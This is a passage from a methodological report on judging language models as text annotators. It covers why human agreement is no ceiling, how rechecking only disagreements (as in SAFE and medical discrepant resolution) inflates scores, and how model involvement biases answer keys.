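*Whose truth is it anyway* objects to the practice on principle. It questions the assumptions that a text has a single correct interpretation, that disagreement between annotators means their labels are unreliable, and that consensus guarantees a valid interpretation. There is no true accuracy to estimate for texts with two defensible readings, and dropping those texts makes the task look more clear-cut than it is.

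### Comparing a model with the agreement between people

Papers often report how well a model matches the key beside how well two people match each other. Suppose a task has two labels, the key is perfect, and a model and two people are each right on 85% of texts, with independent mistakes. The model matches the key on 85% of texts, but the two people agree with each other on only 74.5%. The model appears to be more than ten points ahead, although all three are equally accurate. The gap arises because both people's mistakes affect their agreement with each other, while only the model's mistakes affect its match with the key. If the two labels are equally common, the gap looks even larger in kappa, at 0.70 for the model and 0.49 for the people.

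*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released ahead of its official date, shows the same mismatch with recent models. The researchers studied 17,930 messages between a GPT-4o chatbot and people using it to think about their careers, to find out how often the chatbot did things such as restate or challenge what the person had said. Two people independently coded 100 of the chatbot's messages and 100 of the participants'. For each code, the researchers used the messages on which the two coders agreed as the answer key, and tested four models on the ones they hadn't used as examples in the prompt.

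For restatement, kappa was 0.72 between the two people and 0.97 between GPT-5.6 Luna Pro and the key. For challenges, it was 0.34 between the two people and 0.85 between Claude Sonnet 5 and the key. The chosen model's kappa with the key was higher than the kappa between the two people on nine of the eleven codes that had both.

On the messages in that key, however, each of the two coders would score 100%, because the key includes only messages that both had given the same label. The published figures imply that they agreed about restatement on 89 of the 100 messages. If all the agreed labels are correct, the two coders averaged 94.5% on the full 100, since exactly one of them was right on each of the other 11. The model's kappa of 0.97 corresponds to about one mistake, so it would be right on about 88 of the 89. Nobody scored it on the 11 disputed messages, so its accuracy on all 100 could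 be anywhere from about 88% to 99%, which could make it clearly worse than the two coders or clearly better.

The figure for challenges is less reliable. The code was so rare that the key can have contained only a few examples. Suppose a key of 90 messages contains three challenges. A model that finds all three with one false alarm gets a kappa of 0.85, and a second false alarm lowers it to 0.74. The other three models scored 0.20, 0.32 and 0.39 on this code, and picking the best of four models on so few examples tends to exaggerate how good that model is.

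The study's use of models is still reasonable. Nepal and colleagues needed annotators good enough to label the remaining messages, and they set their pass mark before looking at the scores. But they describe the result for challenges as well above the coders' own agreement. A reader could easily conclude that the model recognises challenges better than the coders do, which the comparison can't establish.

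### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

Researchers once assumed that a system could never score higher than the rate at which people agree. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this belief. They quote six publications that state it, some by leading researchers, but none cites a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find a source either. The same search found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above the agreement between people.

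Some of those 20 may be included because of the mismatch described above, since a system's score against a settled key isn't comparable to the agreement between two individuals. One of the six papers allows a fairer test. In a 2015 competition on extracting timelines from clinical notes, the organisers also measured how well the annotators agreed with the adjudicator, who made the final decisions. Boguslav and Cohen report that many systems scored at least as high as the annotators' agreement with each other, but only a few beat the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator.

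Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to avoid the mismatch, scoring the model against the same annotators whose agreement they measured. Two artificial annotators labelled the same 100 test items, choosing between two labels with probabilities that depended on one property of the item. Each also labelled half of the 1,000 items used to train a simple statistical model. Over 100 repetitions, average kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

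This happens because the annotators' labels scatter around their usual judgement, while the model learns that judgement and gives it every time. Similarly, in the 85% example, a perfect model would match each person on 85% of texts, while the two people would match each other on only 74.5%. A model as accurate as they are would also match each of them on 74.5%. So if a model agrees with individual people more than they agree with each other, and the mistakes are independent, the model is more accurate than they are.

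In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for choosing a label, varied how consistent they were, added random noise to the model's answers, and let the annotators use a second property of each item that was unavailable to the model. The model still scored higher than the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations of these settings. Its margin grew when the annotators' thresholds differed more, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where it scored lower, the annotators had the extra information, and in most of those the model's answers were also noisy.

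A language model with a written codebook may be in a similar position if the coders follow unwritten conventions. It also lacks the simulated model's advantage of having learned from the annotators' own labels. The simulation shows that a model can exceed the supposed ceiling, but not how often a chatbot will. A compromise between two people's thresholds is closer to each of them than they are to each other, but it isn't necessarily correct.

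### A fairer comparison

The simplest remedy is to score another person against the same key as the model, on the same texts. When a dataset is already finished and there is nobody to ask, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, offer a way to limit how accurate the people can have been. Two people agree at least as often as they are both right. If one of them being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. It follows that

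average human accuracy ≤ √(agreement between people)

For the two people who agree on 74.5% of texts, the limit on their accuracy is 86.3%, so the model that matched the key on 85% of texts no longer appears to beat them. The limit still holds if the two people share errors, but it is then looser, because shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy.

For the model, they use a lower limit, which is how often it matches the combined human labels. If that is above the human limit, they conclude that the model beats the average annotator. They tested language models from before the chatbot era, each trained for a single task. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The human limit was 87.9%, and SemBERT, a 2020 model, scored 91.9% on 10,000 pairs. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the human limit was 93.9%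 and StructBERT, also from 2020, scored 97.1%. But with only 1,821 sentences, their method gave at most 62% confidence that StructBERT was really ahead. When the reviews had five grades, no model they list came near the human limit.

The model's lower limit depends on the assumption that, on texts where the combined human label is wrong, the model gives the correct label at least as often as it repeats the wrong one. The annotator who made exactly the experts' mistakes violates this assumption completely. Xu and colleagues found that it held when they asked people and models which colour or shape was most common in a computer-generated picture, where the answer is known. It is less safe for sentence pairs, because the models in that test had trained on labels from the same project that supplied the answer key. The researchers recommend checking the assumption against a few labels known to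 be correct.

### How many reference labels are enough?

Many researchers check a model on a few hundred texts. If it matches the expert labels on 170 of 200, its measured accuracy is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. That interval accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled, not for mistakes in the expert labels.

When a model and a person label the same 200 texts, the gap between their scores depends on the texts where only one of them matches the key. In the earlier example, the model is right 98% of the time and the person 90%. If the experts who wrote the key are also right 90% of the time, the model alone will match it on an average of 18 texts and the person alone on about five. The model's expected lead is 6.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. With a perfect key, the expected lead would be 8 points, with the same margin. The researchers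 would need about 320 texts with the experts' key to be as sure of the result as they would be with 200 texts and a perfect key.

Close contests suffer more. Suppose that a model is right on 90% of texts and a person on 87%, with independent mistakes. This is roughly how often the person would come out ahead on a sample of 200 texts:

| Accuracy of the key | Expected measured lead | Chance that the person comes out ahead |
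|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 points | 17% |
| 90% | 2.4 points | 23% |
| 75% | 1.5 points | 32% |

*In Validations We Trust?* (Song and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion using large-scale simulations of automated text analysis in political communication. Poor validation labels substantially raised researchers' risk of drawing the wrong conclusion about how well the method performed. The article also found that many researchers never check the quality of these labels and that they report their validations in very different ways.

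When a label is rare, the total number of texts is a poor guide to how reliable a model's score is. If one tweet in fifty contains a threat, a random sample of 200 will have about four, and a model's score for recognising threats will depend on those four. Researchers disagree about how large a sample is needed to estimate kappa. He, Baker and colleagues argue from their own simulations that recent calls for much larger samples rest on overly conservative assumptions.

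Adding texts reduces sampling error but not bias, and the FDA gives makers of medical tests the same warning about adding subjects. In the earlier case, shared errors turned a true deficit of 2 points into a measured lead of 10. With 20,000 texts, the researchers would be almost certain of the wrong answer. They would do better to put some of that effort into having a second expert, from outside the project, relabel a few hundred of the texts without seeing the first labels. They could then score the model and the crowd against each expert separately and see whether the model leads both times.

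## What is learned when only the disagreements are rechecked?

Having a second expert relabel hundreds of texts is expensive, and much of the effort is spent on texts that everyone labels the same way. Many researchers therefore recheck only the items on which the model and the human annotators disagree. This selective adjudication saves work and lets researchers credit a model for being right where the existing labels are wrong, which they can't do with a fixed answer key.

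The best-known claim from such a design concerns SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a fact-checking system for long chatbot answers that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It drops facts irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes search queries (five by default), sends them to Google, and decides whether the results support the fact.

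According to VentureBeat, SAFE and human annotators gave the same label to 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the DeepMind researchers found SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators. The researchers concluded that such systems can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, objected that "superhuman" might here mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker", not better than a real fact-checker. He compared this to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. A later section discusses which people a model should have to beat, but the two percentages would be just as hard to interpret if the annotators had been professionals, because neither measures accuracy.

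### How large was SAFE's lead?

Wherever SAFE and the annotators gave the same label, they were either both right or both wrong. Those facts add the same amount to each side's accuracy, so any difference between the two must come from the disagreements:

accuracy gap = share of items in dispute × (share of disputes the model gets right − share the people get right)

SAFE and the human annotators disagreed on 28% of the facts. SAFE was right on 76% of the sampled disagreements, so the annotators were right on at most 24%. SAFE's accuracy across all the facts is therefore higher than the annotators' by at least 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24), or 14.6 percentage points. The gap could be larger because SAFE can also label a fact irrelevant, and with more than two possible labels, both sides can be wrong about the same fact. If the annotators had been wrong on every disagreement, the gap would be 0.28 ×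 0.76, or 21.3 points.

These figures depend on only 100 rechecked facts. A 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from about 67% to 83%, which puts the minimum gap between 9 and 19 points. The other 16,000 facts barely narrow this range, since they only establish how common disagreements were. The 100 also have to be a random sample of the disagreements. If someone had picked the easiest ones to settle, the result might not hold for the rest.

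Even 9 points is a substantial lead. If the adjudication was sound, SAFE was right more often than these annotators on these facts.

### The mistakes that nobody rechecked

SAFE's overall accuracy is unknown because nobody rechecked the 72% of facts on which it agreed with the annotators. This table shows what follows from different assumptions about those facts, if the annotators were right on every dispute that SAFE got wrong.

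| Share of agreed facts on which both are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.3% | 78.7% | 14.6 points |
| 5% | 89.7% | 75.1% | 14.6 points |
| 10% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 14.6 points |
| 20% | 78.9% | 64.3% | 14.6 points |

Every row is consistent with the published percentages. In the top row the annotators make more than three times as many mistakes as SAFE, and in the bottom row 1.7 times as many. A company deciding whether to publish SAFE's verdicts without a human check would care whether 7% or 21% of them are wrong.

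*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a recheck of the 46 records on which OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o had disagreed with human annotators about the arguments in a text. The model was right and the annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 disagreements and 13 of GPT-4o's 31, and both sides were wrong in a few others. The annotators were therefore right more often than the models on these records, by at most 15 records for o3-mini and 5 for GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators and the models may also have agreed on wrong answers, which would count as further errors by the models. They suggest that such cases are very rare or don't exist, because the records on which everyone agrees are probably easier.

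Records on which a crowd worker and a program agree are probably easier, but both can still be wrong. If a false date of birth appears all over the web, a careful crowd worker and a search-based program will both accept it. Medical researchers have studied the effect of assuming that agreed results are correct, and in their best-known example most of the errors are in the agreed cases.

### Discrepant resolution in medicine

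Makers of medical tests face the same difficulty as people who test language models. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains that a new test for an infection may detect cases that the established test misses. If the established test serves as the answer key, those cases count as false alarms. Laboratories therefore began to retest the samples on which the two tests differed and correct the key, a practice called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis.

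The FDA guidance gives an example in which 220 patients take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The last two columns show who really has the condition. A laboratory that retests only the disagreements would not know this for the first and last rows, where the two tests agree.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
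| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The laboratory retests the other nine with a method that is always right, and finds that the new test was right about eight of them. It then corrects the older test's results for those eight and recalculates agreement. The new test now agrees with the corrected results on 219 patients, or 99.5%.

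The new test is right about 212 of 220 patients, so its true accuracy is 96.4%. The older test makes the same mistake in seven of the eight cases the new test gets wrong, so the retest finds only one. The effect is larger on sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom a test detects. Sensitivity appears to be 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, in the revised results, but the new test actually detects 44 out of 51, or 86.3%.

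The revision could have raised the new test's score but not lowered it. A disagreement becomes an agreement if the retest matches the new test's result, and otherwise stays a disagreement. Agreements stay as they are because nobody retests those patients. The FDA points out that even tossing a coin would therefore improve the result. One toss for each of the nine patients would turn four or five disagreements into agreements on average, and raise the new test's score from 95.9% to about 98%.

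The top row of the SAFE table comes from the same calculation. Adding the disputes that SAFE won to the facts on which it agreed with the annotators gives 93.3%. Settling the disputes by coin toss, without checking any facts, would give 72% plus half of 28%, or 86%, on average. The accuracy gap is not inflated in this way, because coin tosses favour each side equally often and so give an average gap of zero.

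Statisticians have criticised discrepant resolution for decades. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is, and that estimates of sensitivity are especially prone to this bias when few samples are abnormal. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, objected to the principle as well as the numbers, arguing that a new test should have no part in deciding the right answer. McAdam, in *AUTHOR'S REPLY* (2001), was surprised and disappointed to learn how often laboratories still used the method.

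Some studies still revise their performance figures after rechecking only the disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a 2026 study of a test for brain infections, reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after the researchers investigated 62 discrepant results, although 34 of those remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) takes a better approach, reporting what the researchers found when they investigated the discrepancies but leaving the performance figures unchanged.

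### Can anyone say how much better the model is?

The FDA guidance warns that retesting only the disagreements can reveal which test is right more often, but that "you cannot quantify how much more". This seems to contradict the gap formula, which quantifies that difference. In the FDA's example, the tests disagree on 9 of the 220 patients. The new test is right for eight of them and the older test for one, so the formula gives a gap of 7 out of 220, or 3.2 percentage points. The full data confirm this, since the new test is right for 212 patients and the older one for 205.

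The formula recovers the difference in overall accuracy, and only for the 220 patients in the study. The FDA's warning is about other quantities that matter more in medicine.

Rechecking only the disputed patients does not give the difference in sensitivity between the two tests. Six of the nine disputed patients have the condition. The new test detects five of them and the older test detects one, a lead of four patients. To express that lead as a percentage, the laboratory would have to guess how many patients have the condition altogether, because 45 of the 51 are among those on whom the tests agree. The laboratory also cannot calculate the ratio of the two error rates. On the disputed patients, the older test makes eight mistakes and the new one makes one. Once the seven mistakes that both tests share are included, the counts are 15 and 8, so the older test makes less than twice as many.

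The gap may also differ in another group of patients, even if the tests are the same. The new test leads by 7.8 points among people with the condition and by 1.8 points among people without it. Its overall lead would be 4.8 points if half the patients had the condition, but 2.2 points in a variant that the FDA also describes, where only 7% have it.

The same goes for text. SAFE's 15-point lead applies to one mixture of true and false statements. On answers from a more reliable chatbot, the lead would grow if SAFE was better than the annotators mainly at confirming true statements, and shrink if it was better mainly at catching false ones. To find out which, researchers would need to report the lead separately for true and false statements, which requires knowing something about the statements that nobody rechecked.

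### When the adjudicator is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the adjudicator is always right. SAFE's lead would disappear if 26 of the 76 verdicts in its favour were mistaken and the annotators had been right on those facts. That is about a third of its wins, a large share, but errors are more likely here because disputed items are the hardest to adjudicate.

Nakamura and colleagues found that subject-matter experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that different language models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts the models labelled differently. If a task has two labels and the experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, this means that an individual expert's accuracy falls from about 96% to about 72%. The drop may be smaller for the kind of work SAFE does, because checking a birthday is easier than interpreting a speech.

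Adjudication errors that affect both sides equally make the lead look smaller than it is. If the adjudicator were right 90% of the time, whichever side was correct, SAFE's measured 76% share of disputes won would imply a true share of 82.5%. Its true lead would then be about 18 points.

Adjudication mistakes that favour one side can create an apparent lead where there is none. Suppose that SAFE and the annotators were each right in half of the disputes. An adjudicator who accepted all of SAFE's correct answers and 52% of its wrong ones would side with SAFE in 76% of them. SAFE would again appear to lead by 15 points, although its true lead would be zero.

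This can happen even when the adjudicator isn't prejudiced. Zhao and colleagues observe that Google returns snippets of web pages that often lack context and can mislead a program that relies on them. Someone who settles a dispute by searching Google may read the same snippet and make the same mistake. Adjudicators may also lean towards the model if they can see its answer, a problem covered in the next section.

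Medical laboratories have faced a very similar problem. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a test that uses PCR, a technique for copying genetic material, to look for several stomach bugs at once. In four of the studies, researchers settled disagreements between this panel and conventional methods by running other PCR tests. The reviewers argue that these tests could not be considered independent and would be expected to favour the panel. The retest did generally favour the panel when the panel had found something that the conventional methods had missed. But when the conventional methods had found something that the panel had missed, the retest more often favoured the conventional methods. So a retest that is related to one of the methods being compared doesn't always favour that method, but when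 it does, the result is weak evidence.

The FDA is stricter still, advising that retest results provide little or no usable information about performance unless the retest is an accepted reference standard. By that rule, asking a few more crowd workers cannot settle whether a model or the original annotators were right.

### Asking new raters about hateful tweets

One of the earliest studies of ChatGPT as an annotator, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), did ask more crowd workers. Huang, Kwak and An took 795 tweets from a dataset of implicit hate speech, meaning posts that express hatred without slurs or open threats. They asked the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each tweet was implicitly hateful, and why. They started a new session for each tweet and collected three answers per tweet.

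Human annotators had already labelled all 795 tweets as implicitly hateful. ChatGPT's combined answer was "hateful" for 636 of them (80%), "not hateful" for 146 and uncertain for 13. Three experienced Mechanical Turk workers then rated each of the 159 disagreements. Their answers were scored as +1 for yes, 0 for not sure and −1 for no. The average was −0.41, so the new raters mostly sided with ChatGPT.

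They then repeated the exercise, but also showed some raters ChatGPT's explanation for its answer and others a short statement, from the original dataset, of what the tweet implied. The last column below shows the result of the gap formula, counting each rater's answer as a verdict and ChatGPT's 13 uncertain answers as a no.

| What the raters saw | Average score | Implied lead for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
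| The tweet only | −0.41 | 8 points |
| The tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 | 10 points |
| The tweet and the human-written statement | +0.29 | −6 points |

The winner depends on what the raters read before answering. The human-written statements are particularly hard to ignore because they assume the tweet is hateful. One tweet asks whether "identitarianism" has a better future than the alt-right label, and its attached statement is "non-white people are enemies". Anyone who accepts that as the tweet's meaning has to call it hateful. But a rater who sees only the tweet may not know that identitarianism is a white nationalist movement, and so may be the one who gets it wrong.

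The sample also contained only tweets labelled "hateful", so a program that called everything hateful would have agreed with the original annotators 100% of the time. Rechecking could find tweets that the annotators had wrongly called hateful, but not hateful tweets they had missed, because those were in another part of the dataset. It also couldn't find ChatGPT's false alarms on harmless tweets. The implied lead of 8 points therefore can't be assumed to hold for tweets in general, even if the new raters were always right.

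Huang and colleagues also write that ChatGPT correctly identified 80% of the hateful tweets. They are counting the original labels as correct for all 795 tweets, but the recheck suggests that many of those labels were wrong. Nobody rechecked the 636 tweets on which ChatGPT and the original annotators agreed. If raters who saw only the text had called some of those harmless too, ChatGPT and the original annotators would both have scored lower on accuracy.

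Their more careful conclusion is that ChatGPT's answers on the disputed tweets are closer to lay people's views, and the first row of the table supports this. They also warn that ChatGPT's explanations are persuasive enough to mislead people when its answer is wrong.

### Rechecking some of the agreed items

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreed items as well. The FDA recommends this to makers of medical tests when checking every patient against the reference standard is impractical. They can check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, as long as they adjust for checking a larger share of the disagreements.

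Suppose a model and a crowd have labelled the same 10,000 texts. They agree on 8,000 and disagree on 2,000, and an expert has time to check 100 of the agreements and 100 of the disagreements.

| | Texts | Checked | Model right | Crowd right | Each checked text stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 25 | 20 texts |
| Agree | 8,000 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 texts |

The model is right on an estimated 70 × 20 + 90 × 80 = 8,600 texts, or 86%. The crowd is right on 25 × 20 + 90 × 80 = 7,700, or 77%, which is 9 points lower.

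Without the weights, the model would appear to be right on 160 of the 200 checked texts, or 80%, and the crowd on 115, or 57.5%. Leaving out the weights makes both look worse than they are and more than doubles the gap between them, because disputed texts make up half of the expert's sample but a fifth of all the texts. If the expert had skipped the agreed texts and assumed they were all correct, the model would have scored 94%.

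The best way to divide the expert's checks between agreed and disputed texts depends on what is being measured. The 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, and checking more agreed texts would not reduce that margin, because they don't affect the gap. The model's accuracy of 86% has a margin of about 5 points, most of which comes from the agreed texts, where each verdict represents 80 others. Someone who cared only about the model's accuracy would do best to spend roughly 145 of the 200 checks on agreed texts, whereas most studies concentrate on the disagreements.

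*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this kind of weighting in simulations of algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a certain condition. Reviewers check every patient an algorithm flags but only some of the others. Across 162 scenarios, ignoring this imbalance produced substantial bias, and accounting for it removed nearly all of the bias. Some bias returned when a patient's chance of being checked also depended on whether the patient really had the condition, because the sample was then no longer random within each group. Researchers would introduce the same kind of bias if they rechecked the agreed texts that looked doubtful.

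Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) are more reserved in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles on judging medical tests without a complete and perfect answer key. They describe several versions of discrepant resolution that also retest some patients on whom the tests agreed, and call for more research into whether these versions remove the bias. The retest in these versions is itself an imperfect test, and sampling cannot correct an adjudicator's mistakes.

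A check of agreed items can be small. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling the attributes of products in online shops, reports a check of labels on which its system and a vote among several language models agreed. An expert examined a random sample of 400 such labels, rejected 12 and was unsure about 6, giving an error rate of 3.0%, or 4.5% if the unsure cases count as errors. The expert could see the label under review, which may have lowered the measured rate. A similar check of 400 agreed facts would have established SAFE's accuracy to within about 3 points.

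The agreed items matter even more when a study compares the model with people who did not write the original labels. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that extracts data from medical studies. On 4,495 data points, it was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. Cao's conference abstract of the same title (2026) calls its performance "superhuman". To make the answer key, adjudicators working blind corrected the original extractions from published reviews.

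Suppose the adjudicators in a study of this kind recheck only the data points on which the model and the published review differ. If the model and the review make the same mistake and the new researchers get it right, nobody rechecks that data point, and the researchers are marked wrong. The gap formula then no longer ensures a fair comparison, because some disagreements between the model and the researchers never reach an adjudicator. How much of otto-SR's 13-point lead is real therefore depends on whether the adjudicators also checked the values on which the system and the original reviews agreed.

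### Ranking SAFE's successor

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues introduced BAFE, an alternative to SAFE that first checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if the page doesn't support it. They judged BAFE by how well it agreed with human annotators, which seems odd given that SAFE had already beaten human annotators. On 786 facts from biographies written by language models, BAFE matched the majority vote of three annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. BAFE was also four times faster and seven times cheaper.

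These annotators had better working conditions than those in some earlier projects. Annotators for FActScore, an older fact-checking method, had to use preset Wikipedia pages, so they could not confirm a true statement that appeared only elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues let their annotators search the whole internet, had each one judge every fact independently, and measured agreement between them at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. Their majority vote is probably more accurate than one hurried worker's label.

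It also gives a rough indication of SAFE's accuracy. If the vote was always right, and the 786 facts were about as hard as DeepMind's 16,000, SAFE's accuracy was about 84%. SAFE and the annotators would then both have been wrong on around 12% of the facts they agreed on in DeepMind's study. Both assumptions are doubtful, but 12% is well above zero.

BAFE's lead over SAFE is 38 facts out of 786, or 4.8 points. The limit on shared errors in the previous section implies that this lead could reverse if the majority vote was wrong on more than 2.4% of the facts and BAFE repeated those mistakes more often than SAFE did. This is possible because both BAFE and the annotators may have relied heavily on Wikipedia. The gap formula suggests a better test, in which a skilled fact-checker rechecks every fact on which the two systems disagree, without knowing which system gave which answer, to see which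 was right more often. There must be at least 38 such facts.

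## What happens when models help to write the answer key?

The fact-checker in that proposed test would work blind. Many studies skip this precaution, and some let a model's output influence the reference labels in other ways before scoring the model against them. Circularity means that the output of the model under test, or of a similar model, helps decide what counts as correct.

Suppose a model labels the sarcastic tweet about Section 230 "negative" while the reference label is "positive". The researchers might recheck this tweet because the model disagreed with the label, but not recheck tweets where the model and the label agree and are both wrong. They might show the reviewer the model's label and its reason, which draws attention to the word "repeal". If two reviewers can't agree, the researchers might count the model's label as a vote. They might also drop a tweet that several models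 get "wrong", on the assumption that it is a bad test item. Each of these steps tends to bring the answer key closer to the model's labels, even if a person approves every change.

### Letting models choose which labels to recheck

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used models only to choose which labels to recheck. They took four public datasets in which each item has a source text, a second text, and a label for whether the second is factually consistent with the first. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and a chatbot's reply calls her the nominee in 2016. The dataset wrongly labels the reply inconsistent.

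The researchers drew 160 items at random from each dataset and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, label each one using four prompts. They averaged the probabilities the models gave to each of the two labels and took the more likely label. Where this combined answer differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers labelled the item again. They worked separately, on items in shuffled order, and saw neither the dataset's label nor the models'. They agreed on 75.7% of the items at first, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences.

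These counts follow from the percentages they report.

| Dataset | Items | Models differed from the label | Experts sided with the models | Label error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (news summaries) | 160 | 63 | 27 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (chatbot replies) | 160 | 55 | 34 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 160 | 28 | 13 | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 160 | 36 | 10 | 6.2% |
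| All | 640 | 182 | 84 | 13.1% |

(They also mention 222 relabelled items, more than the 182 in the table, and don't explain the difference.)

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when measured against the corrected labels. The researchers conclude that many of the models' supposed mistakes were mistakes in the labels. The blind review supports this conclusion, because the reviewers could not see which answer came from the model and so could not favour it.

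The size of the rise is much weaker evidence. Nobody checked the 458 items on which the models' combined answer matched the original label, so its score could rise but not fall, as in discrepant resolution. It rose from 71.6% against the original labels to 84.7% against the corrected ones. Settling the other 182 items by coin toss would have raised it to about 85.8%.

The gap formula is more informative here. The experts sided with the original labels in 98 disputes and with the models in 84, so the models were less accurate than the original labels by 14 items in 640, or 2.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts sided with the models more often on the chatbot replies, by 34 to 21, and with the original labels more often on the paraphrases, by 26 to 10. Overall, the models were more accurate than reported but did not outperform the people who had labelled these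 datasets.

They did far better than a new group of Mechanical Turk workers, whose agreement with each other was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07) even after the researchers had rejected almost half of the submissions. The key was slightly unfair to these workers, because the experts corrected it only where the models' labels differed from it. But the workers' labels were too inconsistent to score well under any corrected key.

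The choice of which labels to recheck also affects which models gain. The experts could change a label only to the one that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had jointly chosen, so any model that gives similar answers benefits. The researchers had also trained two smaller models on the datasets' original labels, and neither improved. One stayed at 87% accuracy and the other fell from 76% to 73%. The researchers explain this by saying that these models had learned the errors in their training labels. That is plausible, but random changes to the disputed labels would probably have lowered their accuracy too. On one measure of how well a model separates the two classes, GPT-4 moved from third place to first, although the model that stayed at 87% was still more accurate than GPT-4.

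The method works well for finding errors. When the models gave more than 95% probability to a label that differed from the dataset's, the experts agreed with the models more than two-thirds of the time.

### Showing adjudicators the models' reasons

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked a similar question but gave the models a much larger role. They used the 235 news summaries in QAGS-C and the 1,600 in SummEval, which are labelled for whether they contain a hallucination, meaning something the article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported phrase they found, or answered "none".

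| | Nahum and colleagues | Atasoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items rechecked | Two models' combined answer differs from the label | At least one of two models differs from the label |
| Adjudicators | Two of the researchers | Two of the researchers |
| What the adjudicators saw | The texts only | The texts, the original label, and both models' reasons and quoted phrases |
| How they settled disagreements | Discussion | Discussion, then a vote that included both models |
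| Items on which everyone agreed | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |

The adjudicators reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They had no prior experience with hallucination research and applied their own definitions of hallucination.

If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five labels decided: the original, one from each of the two models and one from each adjudicator. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the original label was overturned only if both models disagreed with it. This rule can't have mattered much, because the adjudicators initially disagreed on only 5 of the QAGS-C conflicts and 17 of those in SummEval.

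The assumption that all the agreed labels were correct mattered more. On SummEval, measured accuracy rose by 2.3 points for GPT-5 Mini and 3.8 for Gemini. Those figures are hard to interpret. The researchers say they assumed that the unreviewed conflicts would turn out like the reviewed ones, but their own counts would then give rises of about 6 and 11 points. The QAGS-C figures can be worked through exactly.

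| QAGS-C | Before | After | Rise | Rise expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 4.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 8.5 points | 3.6 points |

Both models are counted as right on the 194 summaries where everyone agreed. Of the 41 conflicts, the original labels counted GPT-5 Mini as right on only 8 and Gemini on 12, so almost any new judgement would raise both towards half. Deciding each conflict by coin toss would put both at about 91.3% correct overall. The design therefore accounts for all of GPT-5 Mini's rise and about two-fifths of Gemini's.

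The original labels score 90.6% against the new key, slightly more than GPT-5 Mini. Only Gemini scores higher than the labels, because the adjudicators chose its answer over the label in 21 of the 29 cases where the two differed. If the adjudicators were wrong in seven of those 21 cases, Gemini's lead would disappear.

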